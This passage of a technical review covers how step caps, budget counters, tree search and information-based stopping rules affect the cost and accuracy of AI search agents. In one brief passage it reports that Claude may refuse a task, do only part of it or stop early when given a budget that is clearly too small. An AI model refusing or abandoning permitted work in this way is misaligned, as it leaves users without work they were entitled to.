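| With ReasoningBank (lessons in prose) | 10 | 39.3% | 82,600 |
| With Agent Workflow Memory (written procedures) | 10 | 39.3% | 99,300 |
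| With Agent Skill Induction (small programs) | 10 | 41.0% | 107,300 |

The plain agent used fewer tokens in 15 steps than any of the others in 10. It also had the highest average success with the other two models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B. However, two of the agents with add-ons used slightly fewer tokens with GPT-5.4-mini. Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare agents by total tokens rather than steps.

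In the same table, the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash was already ahead at 10 steps, so the higher cap doesn't explain its lead. The five extra steps added 2.1 points, or 4.0 points when the researchers left the duplicate text in. Both gains exceed the 1.7 points separating the best add-on from the other two, so a difference in caps could easily reverse a ranking of such methods. Raising the cap by half increased the plain agent's token use by only 15%, because many of its runs ended before the limit.

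The researchers ran every configuration three times, which shows how much results vary by chance. On the shopping site, the plain agent with a cap of 15 completed 54.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but 42.3% all three times. Comparing two caps with one run each can therefore miss a real effect of a few points or show a false one.

### Choosing a cap

A developer can choose a cap by running an agent on sample tasks with a high limit and recording how the success rate rises with the number of steps. Let S(K) be the share of tasks completed within K steps, V the value of a completed task and c the price of a step. Raising the cap from K to K′ pays if

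(S(K′) − S(K)) × V > c × (average extra steps per task)

The average number of extra steps is smaller than K′ − K, because runs that have already ended don't use any.

In *Odysseys*, for example, Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks within 100 steps, 50.5% within 120, 59.5% within 150, 67.0% within 180 and 76.5% within 200. A run of 100 steps cost about $2.50, or 2.5 cents per step. About 39 in every 100 runs reached the 100-step cap, so at most about 39 would use any steps beyond it. The table counts all 39 as continuing to each new cap, which overstates the number of extra steps.

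| Change in cap | Extra tasks completed per 100 | Extra cost per 100 tasks | Cost per extra completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 | 6.0 | $19.50 | $3.25 |
| 120 to 150 | 9.0 | $29.25 | $3.25 |
| 150 to 180 | 7.5 | $29.25 | $3.90 |
| 180 to 200 | 9.5 | $19.50 | $2.05 |

If a completed task is worth $5, every increase in the cap pays for itself, so the cap should be at least 200. If it is worth $2, no increase pays for itself on these figures, so the cap should stay at 100 or lower.

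If each extra task is worth $3.50, a developer who looks only at the next increase can set the limit too low. Going from 150 to 180 costs $3.90 per extra task, so that developer would stay at 150. But going from 150 to 200 costs $48.75 for 17 extra tasks, or $2.87 each, so 200 is the better choice.

The steep rise at the end of the curve may be partly misleading. Jang and colleagues report that 29 of the 200 runs reached the 200-step cap, and that Opus 4.6 would have completed 172 tasks (86.0%) if all 29 had eventually succeeded. It did complete 153, a difference of 19, which implies that about ten of the 29 runs had already met every requirement and kept going. If the curve counts a task only when its run ends, those ten all appear at step 200, although some might have passed with a lower cap.

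The same figures put an upper bound on the benefit of a still higher cap. If the 29 runs each took another 100 steps, they would cost about $36 per 100 tasks and complete at most 9.5 more, which is at least $3.80 per additional completed task. Qwen-3.5-9B completed no more of the hard tasks between steps 100 and 200, so the increase wouldn't have been worth its cost at any value of V.

The price of a step is approximate, since later steps usually cost more. The calculation also assumes that the agent would behave the same way under a lower cap. That may not be true if the agent knows its limit, because some agents wait for a stated deadline before answering. Time matters too. Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes to run 100 steps, so with a cap of 200 the longest runs would last about an hour. Someone waiting for the result may prefer a lower cap than they would choose based on cost alone.

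## Telling the agent how much budget remains

A harness can enforce a step cap without telling the agent, but the agent then can't plan around the cap and may run out of steps halfway through a comparison or just before saving a document. Telling the agent its limit lets it run the most important searches first and leave enough steps to write an answer.

Developers who use Claude can set both kinds of limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task, which helps it finish in an orderly way. The countdown is advisory, and Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting, max_tokens, prevents runaway responses by cutting off each response at a fixed length.

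A stated budget can also make an agent stop too early. Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, do only part of it or stop early. Claude also finishes too soon if the developer's software subtracts tokens from the budget while resending the full conversation, because the countdown then falls too fast. Anthropic recommends first measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting near the 99th percentile, a level that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

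### Budget Tracker

Budget Tracker, which Liu and colleagues developed for search agents, is a short block of text that the harness inserts after every tool result. It gives the number of searches and page visits the agent has used and the number it has left. The prompt at the start of the run explains how to adapt:

| Budget remaining | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send 3 to 5 varied queries at once, open up to 2 or 3 pages, explore broadly |
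| 30 to 70% | Send 2 or 3 precise queries, open 1 or 2 pages, fill the main gaps |
| 10 to 30% | Send one focused query, open at most one page, check a critical fact or answer |
| Under 10% | Make one more cheap call only if it is essential, otherwise answer or reply "None" |

To compare agents, Liu and colleagues combined tokens and tool fees into a unified cost:

C = c_token + Σ c_i × P_i

Here c_token is the price of all the tokens the agent used on a question, c_i is the number of calls it made to tool i, and P_i is the price of one call, set at $0.001 for both searches and page visits. The plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, allowed 100 calls per tool, made 15.6 calls per BrowseComp question. These calls cost about 1.6 of the 9.9 cents spent per question, so most of the cost came from tokens.

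The agent with Budget Tracker, limited to 10 calls per tool, answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at 6.8 cents each. The plain agent, limited to 100, answered 12.6% at 9.9 cents. The difference in accuracy is well within the variation between repeated runs, so the benefit is the 31% lower cost.

That comparison changes both the limit and the counter. With the limit held at 10, the counter raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and cost by 1.6 cents. That is about 64 cents per additional correct answer, compared with about two dollars for raising the plain agent's limit from 10 to 100.

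These scores are from 2025 models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. In August, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, measured 89.0% for Opus 5 with a budget of 25 search turns. With accuracy this high, a budget counter can add only a few correct answers, so most of any benefit would have to come from lower cost.

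### Searching more and searching less

The plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent stopped after an average of about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed. It used more than 50 on fewer than 1% of the questions, so raising the limit from 50 to 100 could hardly help. On BrowseComp-ZH, a similar set of 289 Chinese questions, its accuracy stayed at 30.7% at every limit of 30 or more.

A counter can make such an agent search more by showing it that plenty of budget remains. It can also make an agent more sparing when little is left. Liu and colleagues found both effects when they tested Budget Tracker on other kinds of task. The retail tasks in the table are 114 simulated customer-service conversations, and the coding tasks are 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

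| Task and model | Call limit | Success without counter | Success with counter | Calls without counter | Calls with counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
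| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

On the retail tasks, the counter reduced the number of calls when the limit was 10 and slightly increased it when the limit was 50. The largest gain, 18.6 points, came on the coding tasks with a limit of 50, where the number of calls barely changed. The plain agent averaged 46 calls there, so many of its runs must have reached the limit. The counter probably helped the agent stop investigating in time to finish its changes.

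The advice in the prompt depends on the percentage of the budget remaining, so a higher limit leads the agent to explore for longer. An agent with 100 searches is told to explore broadly for about the first 30, while one with 10 searches is told to do so for only about the first three. A generous limit could therefore encourage needless searching on an easy question. In the broken-tool experiment, small models that knew their limit often waited until the last action to answer. A developer should therefore base the stated budget on what the task needs, not on the most they could allow.

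### BATS

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system around the counter, called Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS). It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into those that can produce candidates, such as a profession, and narrower ones that are better for checking a candidate.
2. It writes a checklist of steps and updates it as it searches. Failed steps stay on the list, with the number of calls they used, so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
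3. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate model call compares it with every clue and marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far.
4. The same call decides what to do next. If all the clues are satisfied, it accepts the answer. If a few remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget remains, the agent continues. If a clue is contradicted, or too little budget remains to repair the current approach, the agent pivots to a different one.
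5. A short summary of the attempt, including why it failed, replaces the full record.

Suppose an agent has an answer that fits four of five clues but hasn't verified the fifth. It would probably continue if it had 40 searches left, but with two left it might not be able to check the clue.

After BATS accepts an answer, it starts a new attempt with the remaining budget. It stops when it runs out of calls for either tool, and a judge model then chooses among the accepted answers.

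With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, nearly twice the plain agent's 12.6%. Most of the improvement came from the extra attempts and checks, since the budget counter alone raised accuracy only to 14.6%. Adding planning and verification raised it to 18.7% in a version that stopped at the first accepted answer, and allowing further attempts added the remaining 5.9 points.

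Removing planning from the version that stopped early lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 17.0%. Removing verification lowered it to 15.4%, and removing both lowered it to 14.6%. On BrowseComp-ZH, planning mattered more than verification. Accuracy there fell from 39.1% to 34.6% without planning and to 37.7% without verification. None of these tests removed only the counter, so they don't show how much BATS depends on the agent knowing its budget.

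BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per BrowseComp question, at a cost of about $1.10. That is 11 times the plain agent's cost and works out at roughly $8 per additional correct answer. BATS is better value than running the plain agent several times and taking the most common answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, an early-stopping version of BATS reached just over 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated plain runs cost more than twice as much for a similar result.

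### Budget-aware value tree search

BATS evaluates an approach only when the agent proposes an answer, by which time a bad approach may have used much of the budget. The Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), introduced in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), evaluates every step instead. It keeps a tree of partial runs. Each node records a run up to a certain step, and the program can return to an earlier node to try a different action.

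At each turn, the program picks a node and the model takes one action from there, such as a search. The same model then estimates, from −4 to +4, how much the action raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. The program adds this number to the previous node's score, which is on a scale of 1 to 10. Li and colleagues ask for a change in score because models tend to be overconfident when they rate their overall progress.

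The program divides the scores by 10 and uses them to choose an instruction. At 0.8 or above, the model must answer. If the last action didn't raise the score, the model should try a different query. Otherwise it should take another step in the same direction.

The remaining budget determines which node the program is likely to pick:

P(n) = V(n)^α / Σ V(m)^α, with α = 1/r

V(n) is the score of node n, the sum covers all the nodes the program could pick, and r is the share of tool calls or tokens that remains, whichever is lower. Suppose two nodes score 0.6 and 0.3. The program picks the better one 67% of the time with a full budget, 80% with half the budget left, and 97% with a fifth left. It therefore explores alternatives early and concentrates on the best node near the end.

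If the model has not answered by the time the tool calls run out or only 20% of the tokens remain, the program makes it answer from the highest-scoring node. If the model already has an answer, the program keeps exploring until the budget is gone, then returns the highest-scoring answer. BAVT is therefore a way to use a fixed budget well, but it doesn't save calls on easy questions.

Li and colleagues compared BAVT with a majority vote over repeated independent runs, under the same limits on tool calls and tokens. They used HotpotQA, MuSiQue and two similar question sets. With gpt-oss-20b and five tool calls, BAVT's answers matched exactly on an average of 33.8% of the questions, compared with 19.4% for the independent runs. The independent runs reached 33.4% with 20 calls. With Qwen3-30B, BAVT reached 38.6% with five calls, while the independent runs stayed at about 29% with any of the three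 budgets. Five calls allow few complete runs, so a majority vote is a weak baseline with that budget. A single agent with a running count would have been a more informative comparison.

An ablation with gpt-oss-20b and ten calls shows what each part of the method contributes:

| Method | Exact matches, average of four question sets |
|---|---|
| Independent runs with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree with nodes picked at random | 21.5% |
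| Tree with the critic's scores | 30.9% |
| Tree with scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

The tree alone made results worse, because random choices spread a small budget over too many partial runs. The budget rule then added 7.9 points. But the rule also makes the program favour high-scoring nodes more strongly throughout the run. Without a test of a fixed exponent above 1, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from responding to the budget.

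Li and colleagues also prove that BAVT will reach an answer with any desired probability if its budget is large enough, but the experiments are much better evidence than this proof. The proof assumes that some path exists on which every step raises the score by at least a fixed amount, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The required budget is also huge. If scores start at 0.1 and rise by 0.1 per useful step, the exponent is at most 5, and there are ten nodes to choose from, the formula requires about 19 million steps to guarantee a 95% chance of reaching an answer.

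BAVT suits search because an agent can easily return to an earlier node after an action that only retrieved text, whereas it can't undo sending an email. Li and colleagues list irreversible actions as a difficulty in extending BAVT to websites and desktop software. They also didn't test it on BrowseComp.

### Whether agents know what they will need

A countdown is more useful if the agent can estimate how much the rest of the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required search, software problems and simulated warehouse management.

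The researchers recorded each agent's run without a budget. They then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model to either estimate a range for the remaining cost or report that success within the budget was impossible. On the search questions, the range contained the true cost only 21 to 37% of the time for four of the models, and never for Qwen3-235B. On all four tasks, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it.

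The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. An agent that expects to finish soon has little reason to change its approach, even when it can see how much budget remains.

Lin and colleagues then calculated that if the harness ended each run at the first prediction of "impossible", it would save 28% of the tokens in failed runs for Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other models in between. It would also lower success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask for a prediction at every step. On the search questions, the savings were close to zero because most runs were too short for a warning to help.

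An agent that knows its budget may still exceed it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. They told the models their total and remaining budget at every turn but did not enforce it. With a budget of 36 steps, the 9B model completed 37% of the tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the 9B model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs.

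Further training on task success alone improved the results, but the agents still used similar amounts whatever budget the prompt stated. Training that penalised exceeding the budget made them adapt to it. With a budget of 10 steps, the trained 9B agents made about 1.9 app requests per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. The improvement carried over to budgets they had not seen in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

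One simple reward, which gave credit only for success within the budget, averaged 3.3 percentage points below the best reward at each budget across eight experiments. Cutting off training runs at the limit widened the average gap to 7.6 points, probably because the agents never saw the consequences of overspending. A reward of −1 for any overspending generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets best, but its average gap was 6.0 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this penalty made agents hesitant near the limit, so they gave up on some tasks they could have finished in time.

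## Stopping when searches bring little new information

Step caps and stated budgets limit an agent's searches regardless of what they find. Another approach is to measure how much new information each search adds and stop when it adds little. Information theory provides exact measures, but they require probabilities that a search agent rarely has, so many systems use substitutes such as the share of documents that are new.

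### Entropy, information gain and divergence

Suppose an agent has a list of possible answers and assigns a probability p_i to each. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is:

H(p) = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

Entropy measures an agent's uncertainty about the answer, in bits. It is 0 when the agent is certain of one answer and 1 bit when it considers two answers equally likely. The information gain of a search is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The simplest rule is to stop when the latest gain falls below a threshold.

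For example, an agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three answers, which give an entropy of 1.49 bits. The first search changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowering the entropy to 1.16 bits, a gain of 0.33. The second changes them to 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09, a gain of only 0.05. If the agent stops when the gain falls below 0.1 bits, it stops here. Because it can measure a search's gain only after making the search, an agent that stops by this rule always makes at least one search of low value.

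Suppose instead that the second search finds a reliable page contradicting the leading answer, and the probabilities move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The agent has learned something important, but it is less certain than before. Entropy rises to 1.36 bits and the gain is −0.20, so the rule stops the agent even though it has good reason to keep searching.

Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this problem because it measures how far the beliefs moved, whether or not they became more certain:

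D(new ‖ old) = Σ new_i × log₂(new_i / old_i)

It is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise.

| Beliefs before | Beliefs after | Gain (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.72, 0.19, 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the agent has completely switched from favoring one of the first two answers to favoring the other. The entropy is unchanged, so the gain is zero, but the divergence is the largest in the table.

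Divergence becomes infinite if a search turns up a candidate that previously had a probability of zero. A variant called Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing the old and new beliefs with their average, and it never exceeds one bit.

### Why systems use substitutes

A BrowseComp question that asks for a person's name doesn't come with a list of candidates, and a language model doesn't keep a list of possible answers with their probabilities. A developer can ask the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence is often badly calibrated.

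Measuring gain is easier during training, because the correct answer is known. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, define the gain of a search result o as

log P(y* | H, o) − log P(y* | H)

where y* is the correct answer and H is the record of the run so far. If a result raises the model's probability of the correct answer from 20% to 40%, the gain is one bit. When the gain was negative, the training program told the model to work out what was missing and search for that, so a useless result led to a different search and not to a stop. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 37.3% of questions correctly with 1.7 searches on average. A similar method that explored wherever the model was uncertain reached 36.0% with 3.1 searches. But an agent at work can't calculate this gain, because it doesn't know y*.

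Even with a good measure, a single threshold is hard to set. *IG-Search* (2026) reports the average gain from each search by a trained agent. On questions that need one fact, the first search gained 1.18 and the second 0.24. On questions that need several facts, the first three searches gained 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31. A threshold would have to lie between 0.24 and 0.31 to reject the typical unnecessary second search and accept the typical useful third one. Individual searches vary around these averages, so any threshold in that range would often be wrong.

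Some systems estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it for an answer several times. In a small test with GPT-4.1, *Cognitive Friction* (2026) used the variation among repeated answers as a stand-in for entropy. *TASR* (2026) needs only one model call per round. It adds one passage, asks for an answer, and stops if the answer matches the previous one and the model scores it far enough above the alternatives.

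Comparisons between rounds can miss real changes. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a research system that keeps a list of claims and starts another round of debate if at least 10% of them change in status or confidence. It matches claims by their exact wording, so new, deleted and reworded claims don't count as changes. The system can therefore stop after a round that replaced several claims.

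### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Other substitutes ignore the answer and look at the searches themselves. Soudani and colleagues, who had measured how agents stagnate, built a controller that calculates these signals after every search:

- Document novelty, Nov_t = |D_t \ D_1:t−1| / |D_t|, is the share of the documents from search t that no earlier search returned.
- Query diversity, Div_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_t−1), measures how much the query differs from the previous one. Here e_t is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, and cos is the similarity between two such lists.
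- Criteria coverage, Cov_t = (1/|C|) × Σ W(c, t), is the share of the question's conditions C for which the agent has evidence. W is 1 for a fully covered condition, 0.5 for a partly covered one and 0 for the rest.

If a search returns five documents and two are new, novelty is 0.4. If the question has five conditions, and the agent has fully covered two and partly covered one, coverage is 0.5. Another signal compares the query with the original question to detect when the agent is drifting off the subject.

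The controller, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the signals and chooses one of three actions. "Continue" lets the agent proceed unchanged. "Intervene" calls a model that diagnoses why the search is stuck and writes a very different query, which the harness then runs. "Stop" makes the agent answer from what it has. The prompt sets no numerical thresholds, but it gives novelty the most weight and reserves stopping for runs where novelty has stayed near zero for many searches and several interventions have failed. The controller doesn't always follow these instructions closely. In the run that found Tzeni Karezi, it stopped the search at step 13, when novelty was 0, although novelty had been 0.4 one step earlier.

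The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Agent | Accuracy without controller | Accuracy with controller | Searches without | Searches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
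| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

On average, the controller saved 14 searches and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Without Tongyi DeepResearch, the averages drop to 9 searches and 2 points. That agent often overflowed its context in Liu and Zhu's experiments, so part of its gain may come from having to answer before that happened.

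Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the controller's new queries, so weaker agents also get some help from a stronger model. But the ReAct and WebWeaver agents already ran on Sonnet 4.5, and their accuracy still rose by about the average amount while they made 28% and 32% fewer searches, respectively. The controller's extra model calls took about 10% as long as the agents' own reasoning and searching.

AgentCPM-Report was the only agent that searched longer on this benchmark. It had tended to stop too early, and the additional searches raised the share of relevant documents it found from 18.6% to 30.5%. Its accuracy barely changed, so it apparently couldn't use the extra evidence to answer more questions correctly.

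Soudani and colleagues also ran the controller with some signals removed. Averaging their results over the seven agents separates two effects:

| Signals given to the controller | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 31.2% | 44.4 |
| Novelty, coverage and diversity | 34.5% | 30.5 |
| Novelty and diversity | 33.6% | 28.0 |
| Coverage and diversity | 28.0% | 15.1 |
| Novelty only | 31.5% | 23.8 |
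| Diversity only | 34.3% | 41.6 |

Novelty accounts for most of the reduction in searches. Alone, it nearly halved the number of searches without lowering average accuracy, although Tongyi DeepResearch again raised the average, and the other six agents lost 1.4 points. Diversity alone gave almost the full gain in accuracy but cut few searches, probably because it led the controller to redirect agents more than to stop them. With only coverage and diversity, which don't show whether an agent is still finding new documents, the controller stopped far too early, and every agent except Tongyi DeepResearch became less accurate than it was without a controller.

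Even when it used novelty, the controller stopped some runs too early. On the translated news topics, AgentCPM-Explore made half as many searches with the controller, and the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, 18% of the runs that the controller stopped had found fewer relevant documents than the same agent found without it, and 35% had found more.

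Stopping an agent after it has found the answer can also lead it to respond incorrectly. The answer to one question was the short film *Lipstick*. By step 13, the agent had found a description of the film and was checking whether its director had made another film about bullying. That search returned nothing useful and the controller stopped the run, but the agent's final answer did not name the film. Without the controller, the agent answered correctly after 37 steps.

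### Stopping when beliefs stop changing

An agent can apply the divergence rule directly when the possible answers are known in advance. In *When More Evidence Hurts*, Sun and Guo (2026) built an agent that decides whether a medical treatment helps, harms or has no effect. At each step it retrieves abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, adds the reported causes and effects to a graph, and recalculates the probability of each answer. It stops when the divergence between the new and previous probabilities falls below 0.01.

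The stopping rule was based on changes in the agent's probabilities rather than their values, because the agent was overconfident. A rule such as "stop at 90%" would have ended the search too soon.

A second test uses a small model trained to recognise graph states where the agent tends to be right. The agent also stops if this model's score falls well below its earlier peak or levels off.

Longer searches can make this agent less accurate, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but each published study reports a benefit with probability ½ + b. If the agent counts studies and goes with the majority, its chance of wrongly finding a benefit after t studies is approximately

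Φ(b√t / σ), with σ² = (½ + b)(½ − b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b = 0.1, that chance is about 68% after 5 studies, 82% after 20 and 98% after 100. More reading makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer. The actual agent weighs studies in a more complicated way, but in simulations its error rate rose just as quickly.

The test used 140 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. Half of the treatments were beneficial and half had no effect. Sun and Guo recorded full runs of up to 20 steps and applied each stopping rule to the same recordings.

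| Rule | Accuracy | Accuracy on treatments with no effect | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3 steps | 64.3% | 47.1% | 2.9 |
| Cap of 5 steps | 64.3% | 50.0% | 4.7 |
| Cap of 10 steps | 62.9% | 42.9% | 8.1 |
| Cap of 20 steps | 61.4% | 40.0% | 11.4 |
| Divergence below 0.01 | 69.3% | 60.0% | 4.3 |
| Divergence and trained model | 69.3% | 61.4% | 3.7 |
| Best step, chosen in hindsight | 77.1% | 65.7% | 3.7 |

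The divergence rule was clearly better than a cap of 20. Its lead shrinks to seven questions out of 140 against a cap of 3 or 5, which is a fairer comparison because these caps use a similar number of steps. Claude Sonnet, answering from memory without searching, was only three questions behind. The advantage is clearer for treatments with no effect, where Sonnet scored 42.9%. The trade-off was that the agent recognised fewer of the beneficial treatments, 77.1% with both tests compared with 82.9% under the cap of 20.

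Sun and Guo also tried three rules based on the graph rather than the beliefs, such as stopping when the agent finds no new causal paths. These resemble rules based on document novelty. None exceeded 67.1% overall or 50.0% on treatments with no effect. A graph may stop growing because the treatment has no effect or because the agent hasn't found the right studies, and these rules don't distinguish between the two.

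### Predicting the next gain

The rules so far use the results of the latest search. *HEPUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict what the next search will add. Its system answers questions about particle physics using publications from BESIII, an experiment in Beijing. After each round of searching, a lightweight model produces probabilities for the answer. A predictor then estimates how much another round would change them, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence. It learned from earlier runs, using features such as the current entropy, the share of new documents and the last three gains.

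The controller computes a value between 0 and 1 from the predicted gain, the number of rounds, the number of searches and a score for how stable the answer has been. The agent stops when this value exceeds 0.7. To prevent very early stops, the agent must complete at least two rounds, and it can't stop after a round in which every search returned nothing.

On 1,000 physics questions, the controller cut the average number of rounds from 5.23 to 2.98 and the number of tokens from about 69,000 to 38,000. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.1% (48.0% in the paper's text), so the controller saved about 1.4 million tokens for each correct answer lost. On HotpotQA, where agents had averaged only 2.14 rounds, it cut the average to 1.83, and the score fell from 81.5% to 80.7%.

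Two older methods for deciding when to retrieve did worse on the physics questions. Adaptive-RAG, which judges a question's difficulty in advance, reached 43.7% with two rounds, and FLARE, which searches when the model is unsure of its next words, reached 25.4% with five. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that neither is directly comparable. They did not test a fixed cap of three rounds, which would have used about the same number of searches, so the results show that these agents searched too much, but not that predicting the gain from another round works better than a fixed cap.

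Shang and colleagues chose the threshold by searching through 14,000 combinations of settings. They rejected any combination that reduced the share of questions for which the system found all the necessary documents by more than two percentage points, then chose the one that saved the most rounds. *GainCtrl* (2026), which predicts how much an agent's current attempt can still improve, sets its threshold similarly, by replaying complete recorded runs with each candidate threshold and discarding thresholds that lose more quality than the developer allows. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold for any of these rules, because the numbers have no meaning outside the system that produces them.

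### Leaving a region of the web

Some tasks have no single answer for the agent to hold beliefs about. For example, a researcher might want to find every university that runs a support programme for autistic students. For such tasks, the gain from searching is the number of relevant pages found, and the agent has to decide when to leave one part of the web for another.

Information foraging theory compares a searcher deciding when to stop to an animal deciding when to leave a patch of berries. *Information Farming* (2026) explains that the theory predicts a searcher will leave a patch once the expected gain from staying falls below the average gain available elsewhere. A patch worth staying in when food is scarce may therefore not be worth it when food is plentiful.

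*PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) applies this to web agents. A patch is the top ten results for one search query and the pages reachable from them through links. If each page has eight links and the agent follows them three levels deep, a patch contains about 5,850 pages.

After visiting τ pages in a patch and finding G relevant ones, the agent has a yield of G/τ. It leaves when this yield falls below a reference level, which can be a fixed threshold, the average yield of earlier patches, or a moving average that gives recent patches more weight. If 6 of 40 pages were relevant, the yield is 0.15, and an agent whose earlier patches averaged 0.25 moves on. Instead of G/τ, the agent can use the predicted yield of the ten most promising links it hasn't followed. The predicted yield reacts faster, because a patch that starts well keeps a high average yield long after it stops producing relevant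 pages.

West and Dragut tested these rules on four collections, with a budget of 10,000 pages each. The table shows the share of target organisations the agent found.

| Rule for leaving a patch | US universities | Fortune 500 job pages | US law schools | Autism programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| After 50 pages | 16.1% | 18.4% | 72.6% | 30.8% |
| Yield below fixed threshold | 14.8% | 23.8% | 85.3% | 39.1% |
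| Yield below average | 2.4% | 17.0% | 72.6% | 31.6% |
| Yield below moving average | 4.4% | 19.8% | 70.6% | 26.3% |
| Predicted yield below average | 20.3% | 20.6% | 79.2% | 33.1% |
| Predicted yield below moving average | 15.5% | 24.6% | 86.8% | 35.3% |
| Best deep-research agent | 1.8% | 15.0% | 93.4% | 17.3% |

A simple cap of 50 pages per patch did better than several of the more elaborate rules. Both rules based on predicted yield beat the cap on three of the four topics, and one of them also beat it on the fourth, universities. The fixed threshold did well too, but the researchers had tuned it for each topic in preliminary runs. Each result comes from a single run on the live web, so differences of a few points mean little.

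The fixed threshold did best on the autism programmes, the rarest target. Most patches in that search contained nothing, so the average yield of earlier patches fell almost to zero. A rule that compares the current patch with that average can therefore keep an agent in a poor patch.

The deep-research agents, which stop when they have enough for a report, did best on law schools because the accrediting body publishes a complete list. An agent that has found that page has little reason to explore further. The deep-research agents had no page budget and generally used far fewer tokens, so their results in the other columns partly reflect how early they stopped.

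### New pages that don't help

Under document novelty, any unseen page counts as progress. In the Karezi run, novelty was 1.0 for both the controller's fruitless query about Turkish actresses and its successful one about Greek actresses. An agent can keep its novelty high indefinitely by changing the subject, so Soudani and colleagues also compare each query with the original question.

Relevant pages can mislead a rule in the same way if it counts the wrong thing. On the university topic, any page on a university's website counted as relevant. The agent that compared its yield with the average visited 2,457 pages in one patch, on the University of Chicago's website. Its yield there was high because 2,399 of those pages were relevant, but it found only 28 different sites. By the end of the run it had found about 46 of the 1,928 universities, compared with about 390 for the best rule. It would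 have left the patch sooner if it had counted new universities instead of new pages.

A measure based on the agent's beliefs avoids both mistakes, because pages about the wrong actresses or another page about Chicago barely change those beliefs.

### A dry spell before a decisive find

The same property makes belief-based rules prone to stopping too early. In the Karezi run, the first seven steps found no relevant documents and probably changed the agent's beliefs very little. A rule that stopped at the first small change would have ended the run before the Greek search at step 8. In the run about Edward Norton, the agent spent more than 20 steps on the wrong towns before the controller suggested Columbia, Maryland, which led to the actor's grandfather.

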